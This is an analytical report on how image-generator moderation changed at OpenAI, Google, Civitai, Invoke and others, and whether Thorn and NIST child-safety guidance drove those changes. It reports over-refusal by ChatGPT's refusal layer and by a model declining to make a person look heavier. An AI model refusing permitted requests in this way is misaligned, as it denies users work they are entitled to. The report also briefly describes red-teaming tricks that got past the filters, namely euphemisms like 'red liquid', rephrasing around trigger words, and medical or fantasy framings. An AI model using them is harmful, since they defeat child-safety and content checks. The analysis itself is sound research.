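OpenAI has described the filters on its image generators since 2022, so its publications show how moderation changed at one large developer. Eleven companies, including OpenAI, have also promised Thorn they will report on how they protect children. These records give some evidence on whether guidance changed developers' filters or mostly described what they had already built.

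### OpenAI's filters from DALL·E 2 to Images 2.5

OpenAI began testing DALL·E 2 with a small group of users in April 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), these users had made over 3 million images by mid-May, and the company had already improved its text filters. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that the company rejected attempts to depict celebrities and politicians, as well as uploaded photographs with realistic faces.

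DALL·E 3 followed in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists five safeguards around the image model:

- ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt for the image model.
- Prompt classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation model, checked the user's messages.
- Blocklists covered several categories of forbidden text. OpenAI based them on its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users.
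- ChatGPT rewrote prompts, for example to remove the names of public figures and describe branded products in generic terms.
- Image classifiers checked the finished pictures.

Rewriting a prompt can spare the user a refusal. If a customer of the birthday-card company asked for Captain Biscuit, a system like this could draw an unnamed sea captain instead. But early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people the user hadn't asked for.

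OpenAI changed several safeguards after its own tests. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures, sometimes when the prompt hadn't named one. OpenAI extended its blocklist of names and added a classifier to detect public figures in generated images. Testers also got around the text filters by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. OpenAI concluded that checking prompts wasn't enough and that it needed several layers of safeguards.

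#### Training the output filter

OpenAI took several attempts to build its classifier for sexual images. It first labeled each training picture according to whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. Many labels were wrong because a flagged prompt can produce a harmless picture. OpenAI then corrected the labels using an image classifier from Microsoft, after people had checked 1,024 pictures to find a suitable threshold.

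The classifier still missed pictures in which only a small area was sexual. To fix this, OpenAI took a large set of harmless pictures and pasted sexual images over a fifth of each one. It also made copies with harmless patches in the same places, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. Finally, it ran the classifier on three parts of each picture and used the worst score.

On 64 difficult images, the original classifier caught one and the final version caught 50. On a separate test, the false-positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while recall barely changed. OpenAI did this work before Thorn and NIST published their guidance, in response to failures it had discovered on its own.

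#### Language models take over more of the work

OpenAI still used blocklists when it released Sora, its video generator, in December 2024. The *Sora System Card* (2024) lists them alongside the moderation model, output classifiers and a customized version of GPT, OpenAI's language model. The GPT filter checked the prompt, any upload and the output together. It handled a few difficult subjects, such as deceptive videos and other companies' characters.

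Testers worked out which words triggered Sora's safeguards and rephrased their prompts to avoid them. Medical and fantasy settings also made it easier to get sexual videos until OpenAI added further protections. The company used these results to adjust its blocklists and classifier thresholds, so it was still maintaining blocklists after it began using a language model as a filter.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three stages of safeguards for GPT-4o's image generation, which OpenAI released in March 2025. ChatGPT could refuse the request, text and image classifiers could block it, and a reasoning model and CSAM classifiers checked the finished picture. The description no longer includes blocklists.

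Some of GPT-4o's rules still depended on names. It refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI needed a record of who had opted out, but it doesn't say whether the software matched names in the prompt or used a trained model to recognize them.

By April 2026, when OpenAI released Images 2.0, safety classifiers screened requests before they reached the reasoning model, which checked prompts and uploads as well as finished pictures. In the September 2026 system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced the reference to classifiers at the first stage with "LLM-based policy checks" (LLM stands for large language model).

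| System | Checks before generation | Checks on the result | Blocklists listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | ChatGPT refusals, prompt classifiers, prompt rewriting | Image classifiers | Yes |
| Sora, December 2024 | Moderation model, customized GPT | Classifiers, customized GPT | Yes |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | ChatGPT refusals, text and image classifiers | CSAM classifiers, reasoning model | No |
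| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Safety classifiers, reasoning model | Reasoning model | No |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Language-model policy checks, reasoning model | Reasoning model | No |

The last change may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI still lists text and image classifiers among its safeguards for Images 2.5 and says the system has the same foundations as the one for Images 2.0. OpenAI may have replaced the first-stage classifiers with a language model, or described a similar arrangement in different words.

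#### Whether OpenAI still uses blocklists

In October 2025, seven months after the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) named blocklists among its safeguards and said that some of the lists came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The missing references to blocklists therefore don't show that OpenAI stopped using them.

But that publication covers all of OpenAI's services and doesn't specify what the lists contain. They could be the IWF's lists of web addresses or image fingerprints, which OpenAI could use without checking image prompts against a word list. OpenAI's use of word lists is therefore documented for images in 2023 and for video in 2024, but whether it still uses them is unknown.

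#### Wrongful refusals in the GPT-4o tests

Unlike the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, the GPT-4o card reports how often the system refuses acceptable requests. OpenAI tested the filters alone and then with ChatGPT's own refusals added. The table converts the card's scores into failure rates.

| Prompts | Unsafe result, filters alone | Unsafe result, with ChatGPT refusals | Wrongful refusal, filters alone | Wrongful refusal, with ChatGPT refusals |
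|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, ChatGPT's refusals reduced unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points and increased wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. If both rates are shares of the same prompts, these refusals blocked about five acceptable requests for every unsafe result they prevented. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the rates, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

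The real-world prompts produced far fewer wrongful refusals than the testers' prompts. But their unsafe rate was higher, and it barely improved when OpenAI added ChatGPT's refusals. A developer looking only at the testers' prompts would have overestimated both the safety benefit and the number of wrongful refusals that the extra layer brings in everyday use.

### What other developers disclose

#### Google and Stability AI

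Google describes what its filters block in more detail than how they work. Google Cloud, which rents Google's image models to developers, returns a numerical code when a filter blocks something. The code identifies the subject, such as violence or celebrities, and usually whether the problem was in the prompt or the picture. Some filters check only prompts, such as those for vulgar language and personal information. Another checks only finished pictures, for people's faces, if the developer's settings forbid them.

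As with OpenAI's error messages, a developer can use the codes to decide whether to reword a prompt or try again, but can't tell from them whether the filter used a trained model or a list of words. Google's celebrity filter could use a list of names for prompts and face recognition for pictures, or a single model for both.

Stability AI discloses even less about its prompt filters. Its *Stable Safety* says that the company applies "robust filters on prompts and outputs" in its hosted services, but doesn't name a technique. The company also removes unsafe images from training data for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone, and uses the IWF's list of image fingerprints.

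#### Civitai and other signatories

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the annual progress report on the companies' commitments, gives more detail. It collects what each company told Thorn it has done, but Thorn didn't audit the answers.

Civitai, which hosts image models made by others, gives the clearest account of a system that combines both kinds of filter. It checks prompts with keywords and a trained model. The model also takes the user's earlier prompts as input, since these can reveal an intention that isn't clear from a single prompt. Staff review every flagged prompt. A second set of models scans the finished pictures for minors and sexual content, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%.

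That accuracy is low for such a serious harm. It also combines missed violations with false alarms, so it doesn't show which mistake is more common. Civitai had trouble deciding where to draw the line for anime-style children and sends difficult cases to senior moderators.

Invoke, which sells image-generation software, monitors prompts in its hosted service with a tool it operates. It doesn't say whether the tool uses a list, a trained model or both. Invoke reports finding no case in which the tool missed an abusive prompt and the user went unreported. This is weak evidence that the tool catches most abusive prompts, because Invoke had no filter on finished images that might have revealed a miss.

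Meta trains its models to recognize prompts about child exploitation and checks responses before showing them to users. Mistral AI, a French developer, uses its own classifiers on prompts and uploaded images, but relies on another company, Black Forest Labs, to generate pictures. As of the annual report, Mistral hadn't confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to prevent child abuse images and had no check of its own for abusive output.

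Metaphysic, which produces video for film studios, doesn't need a public prompt filter because only its employees can use its models, and people review everything the models make. A service with millions of users couldn't work this way.

| Company | Prompts | Finished images | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trained models for child abuse; filters for other subjects | Filters by subject | The technique for most subjects |
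| Stability AI | Filters | Filters | The technique at both stages |
| Civitai | Keywords and trained models | Its own trained models | Accuracy of the prompt filter |
| Invoke | Its own monitoring tool | No abuse detection as of the annual report | Whether the tool uses a list or a model |
| Meta | Models trained to recognize child exploitation | Automated detection | The technique for outputs |
| Mistral AI | Its own classifiers | No abuse detection as of the annual report | The safeguards of its image supplier |

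#### Filters that developers can buy

A small company can buy much of its safety tooling instead of building it. Civitai uses two of Hive's tools to help check the sample images and labels that accompany uploaded models. One recognizes types of content, and the other estimates characteristics such as age. Invoke started with a third-party prompt monitor, then switched to its own.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails are commercial filters that combine the two approaches. Both offer trained models for common harms and let customers add their own lists of blocked words. The card company could put "Captain Biscuit" on such a list.

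### Blocked prompts in the progress reports

Companies that signed Thorn's commitments can report through its survey, publish their own transparency reports, or both. Thorn (2025) summarizes several sets of figures that Civitai and Invoke provided in their first year. Each count is a running total since the company joined.

| Progress report | Forbidden prompts, Civitai | Forbidden prompts, Invoke |
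|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | No figure | Had only just joined |
| October 2024 | Over 120,000 | 73 |
| January 2025 | Over 252,000 | 2,822 |
| Annual report, to April 2025 | 338,292 | 3,302 |

Invoke's total jumped after October, around when it replaced the third-party monitor with its own. The new tool might have caught prompts that the old one missed, but it might also have flagged more innocent ones, or more people might have tried to misuse the service. The total then dropped sharply in the last quarter. Invoke's bans and warnings may have been working, or users may have learned to avoid the filter.

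The annual report contains no comparable count from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Google reports more than 600 cases in 2024 of users uploading apparent CSAM with a prompt, and Anthropic reports 859 uploads. Both figures count matches between files, and Anthropic's models don't generate pictures, so neither figure is evidence about filters for image prompts.

#### What the counts can show

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, cites "hundreds of thousands of attempts" that companies detected and blocked as a sign that its approach works. Civitai accounts for 99% of the two published prompt totals. The figures do show that many people try to produce abusive images on Civitai, which has promised to stop them, and that its filters catch many attempts.

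The companies' totals of blocked attempts don't show what share of attempts the filters catch. A company with a poor filter could report more blocks than one with an excellent filter if it faced much more abuse. The totals also don't include wrongful blocks, and nobody outside the companies has checked a sample.

Civitai reports showing 1,691,460 warning messages, exactly five times its number of forbidden prompts. It says it shows warnings earlier in the process, before it has established what a user intends. That explains why warnings outnumber confirmed violations, but the exact multiple suggests the figure comes from a calculation or a fixed rule rather than a separate count.

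Civitai and Invoke also report users based on different evidence. Civitai sent NCMEC, the US reporting center, 191 reports, one for each abusive picture a reviewer confirmed. Invoke sent 3,302, matching its count of forbidden prompts. It says its detection errs toward false positives, but its staff review detections every day and may have removed the false alarms before counting. If they didn't, Invoke could have reported some customers over innocent prompts.

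### Changes that followed the commitments

The best evidence that guidance changed a filter comes from Civitai. The company signed in April 2024 and made its first report three months later. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) noted that Civitai had no automatic check on the pictures made by the models it ran and would need one to meet its commitment. Civitai reported no progress in October, blaming other priorities. By January 2025 it had introduced trained models to look for minors and sexual content in finished pictures.

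Thorn had publicly identified a specific gap, and Civitai filled it within about six months. This order of events fits the idea that the commitment at least made the change happen sooner. Civitai might have made the change anyway, though, since a site that hosts image models has other reasons to worry about illegal pictures.

The same reports provide no evidence that guidance affected Civitai's choice of prompt filter. Civitai's first report already describes a filter that combines keywords with a trained model, and the annual report describes it in nearly the same way. Thorn's advice names no technique for detecting abusive prompts, so Civitai could meet it without changing anything.

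Invoke offers weaker evidence of the guidance's influence. It joined in July 2024 and had added prompt monitoring by October, but there is no earlier report to compare against. It also began using Thorn's list of model fingerprints to automatically block uploads of models adapted to produce child abuse images. The guidance's influence is easier to trace here, because Thorn supplied both the list and the advice to keep such models off the service.

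OpenAI's documents contain a smaller sign of influence. In its system cards for Sora and GPT-4o, the company says it tests its safeguards for child abuse "in accordance with Thorn's recommendations." This is about testing and doesn't explain why OpenAI chose classifiers or language models as safeguards.

#### Commitments without results

Not all signatories followed through. According to its annual report, Invoke still couldn't detect known CSAM in uploads or abusive images in its output. Civitai still wasn't testing new models for their ability to produce child abuse images before hosting them. Mistral had stopped using Thorn's service for matching known CSAM, and Metaphysic twice postponed or failed to complete its plans for regular adversarial testing.

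The commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Meta (2024) promised to apply the principles "as appropriate." OpenAI's *Introducing Child Safety Blueprint*, which announces a later framework, quotes a supporter who argues that any voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and whether companies accept being held to them. Civitai's output filter supports that argument, because the company acted on a precise, published criticism.

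### Contracts, licenses and hosting rules

Guidance could also reach developers through a model's terms of use. Stability AI's license for its most capable models prohibits unlawful or exploitative use, and Meta's policy for its open models prohibits using them to exploit children. As the companies describe them, these terms prohibit certain uses but do not require users to install a filter.

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], a downloadable image editor, in 2025 under a license that requires noncommercial users to run filters or review the images manually. The company supplies filters with the model. A business that depends on the license has a reason to comply, unlike someone who makes illegal pictures in private. The license allows any kind of filter, so it doesn't favor trained models over word lists.

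A company that buys image generation from a supplier can ask about filters before it signs a contract, but this step is easily missed. Mistral, for example, had promised to protect children across its services, but its image supplier wasn't on Thorn's list of signatories, and Thorn recorded Mistral's failure to confirm the supplier's safeguards as a gap. The card company would have the same gap if it rented a generator and assumed that the owner had put all the necessary safeguards in place.

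Default settings may affect small developers more than written advice does. A company that uses Google's or OpenAI's image models through an API gets their filters automatically. OpenAI said in the Sora card that it scans business customers' traffic for CSAM unless they meet strict criteria for an exemption, and it bans developers who repeatedly break its child-safety rules. Many developers therefore use learned filters without reading any guidance or comparing the filters with a blocklist.

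Hosting rules can stop a harmful model from reaching users. Civitai reports removing 282 models after discovering that they could produce child abuse images or related material, and only 15 returned with protections added. It keeps some other models on its own servers, where its filters apply, and doesn't let people download them. This matches Thorn's advice for models that are hard to fix, but Civitai was already doing it by its first report.

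#### From voluntary advice to enforceable rules

Besides seeking promises from developers, Thorn works with lawmakers and with organizations that set technical standards. It argues that standards make outside audits possible. In September 2025, a working group at the IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, voted to send a draft standard based on *Safety by Design* to ballot. Thorn has also released a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute.

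Law seems to have influenced Mistral's testing more than the company's voluntary commitment did. Mistral told Thorn it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before settling on a process for testing its models. X's restrictions on Grok and the withdrawal of "nudify" services from Australia also followed pressure from regulators. None of these cases involved an order to replace a blocklist with a classifier.

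### Practices that came before the guidance

The timing suggests that guidance was not the main reason developers built learned filters. In October 2023, OpenAI already had the layers that NIST later described (prompt classifiers, blocklists and output filters) in one of the best-known image generators. That was six months before companies signed Thorn's commitments, nine months before NIST published its *Generative AI Profile* and about a year before NIST's report on synthetic content.

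Midjourney, which isn't among Thorn's signatories, replaced general word blocking with an AI moderator in 2023, before any of these publications appeared. It did so because users kept running into refusals over ordinary words.

Companies also helped write the guidance. Civitai describes itself as part of the working group behind the commitments, and Stability AI says it helped create a *Safety by Design* toolkit. Thorn in turn gave NIST early feedback on the agency's synthetic-content report. A company's practices may therefore match the guidance because the company told the publisher what it was already doing.

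The guidance can still be useful. Large developers can discover through expensive testing that they need to check finished pictures, and a publication can pass that lesson to companies without the same resources. Civitai and Invoke are roughly the kind of companies that would benefit. The guidance would spread to them a practice that others had invented, so its effect wouldn't appear in OpenAI's history.

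### Other reasons for the change

#### Better models and new features

OpenAI's filters changed partly because its generators gained new abilities. DALL·E 3 worked mainly from text, while GPT-4o could edit an uploaded photograph. At launch, OpenAI prohibited edits to realistic pictures of children, a rule that a word list can't enforce.

OpenAI therefore built a classifier that sorts uploads into images with a realistic child, images with only realistic adults, and images with no realistic person. In a test, it identified 97% of the images with children, but a fifth of the images it labeled as showing a realistic child did not show one. OpenAI set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so young-looking adults could be unable to edit their own photographs.

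Language models also became good enough to apply a policy to a prompt and a picture together. OpenAI first used them this way for selected subjects in Sora, and later for every input and output of its image generators. OpenAI says it added safeguards in Images 2.0 because more realistic pictures raise the risk of convincing deepfakes. It doesn't mention outside guidance as a reason.

#### Cost and delay

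A more effective check is not always worth the added delay. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried having a second language model revise each prompt so that pictures would show a more varied range of people. The best version scored 77.1 on OpenAI's internal test, but the company released a simpler system that scored 64.0, partly because it was faster. The test did not cover forbidden content, but an additional language-model filter would have added a similar delay.

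With Sora, OpenAI could hide that delay by running its GPT filter while the model generated the video. As language models become faster and cheaper, developers can use them on more requests. This could explain the move from checking selected subjects in 2024 to checking all image requests against policy in 2026, although OpenAI hasn't published the costs.

#### Fewer refusals for customers

OpenAI also wanted to refuse fewer image requests. The head of its model behavior team, who blogs as reservoirsamples, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that with the launch of GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to more precise rules about real harm. The post cites "more precise technical levers" as one reason the company could be more permissive.

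OpenAI's examples are mostly requests that an overcautious filter would refuse. Without clear rules, its model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavier is offensive. OpenAI also decided not to ban swastikas altogether, because teachers and historians have reasons to show them. That policy requires a filter that takes context into account, which a blocklist can't do.

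OpenAI made the same change for public figures. With DALL·E 3, it tried to block all pictures of them, partly with a list of names. With GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, but still prohibited sexual or hateful ones. Its moderation then depended more on judging what a picture would show. Child-protection guidance can hardly explain the decision, since it doesn't recommend allowing more pictures of public figures.

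This account comes from an OpenAI employee defending a controversial launch, so it probably understates the company's commercial interests. Users who get fewer refusals are more likely to keep paying. But a commercial motive would strengthen the case that customer demand, not published advice, pushed OpenAI toward learned filters.

#### Scandals

Developers tend to add restrictions quickly after public embarrassment. Midjourney blocked the word "arrest" after fake pictures of Donald Trump spread, and X limited who could use Grok's image tools before it announced a ban on certain edits. Blocking a word or limiting access is much faster than training a classifier.

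A scandal may lead a company to add entries to its blocklist in the short term, even if complaints about the resulting wrongful refusals later encourage it to adopt a learned filter. Midjourney went through this sequence within a year. OpenAI added names to its blocklist without a public scandal, because it found unwanted pictures of public figures during an early trial of DALL·E 3, before launch.
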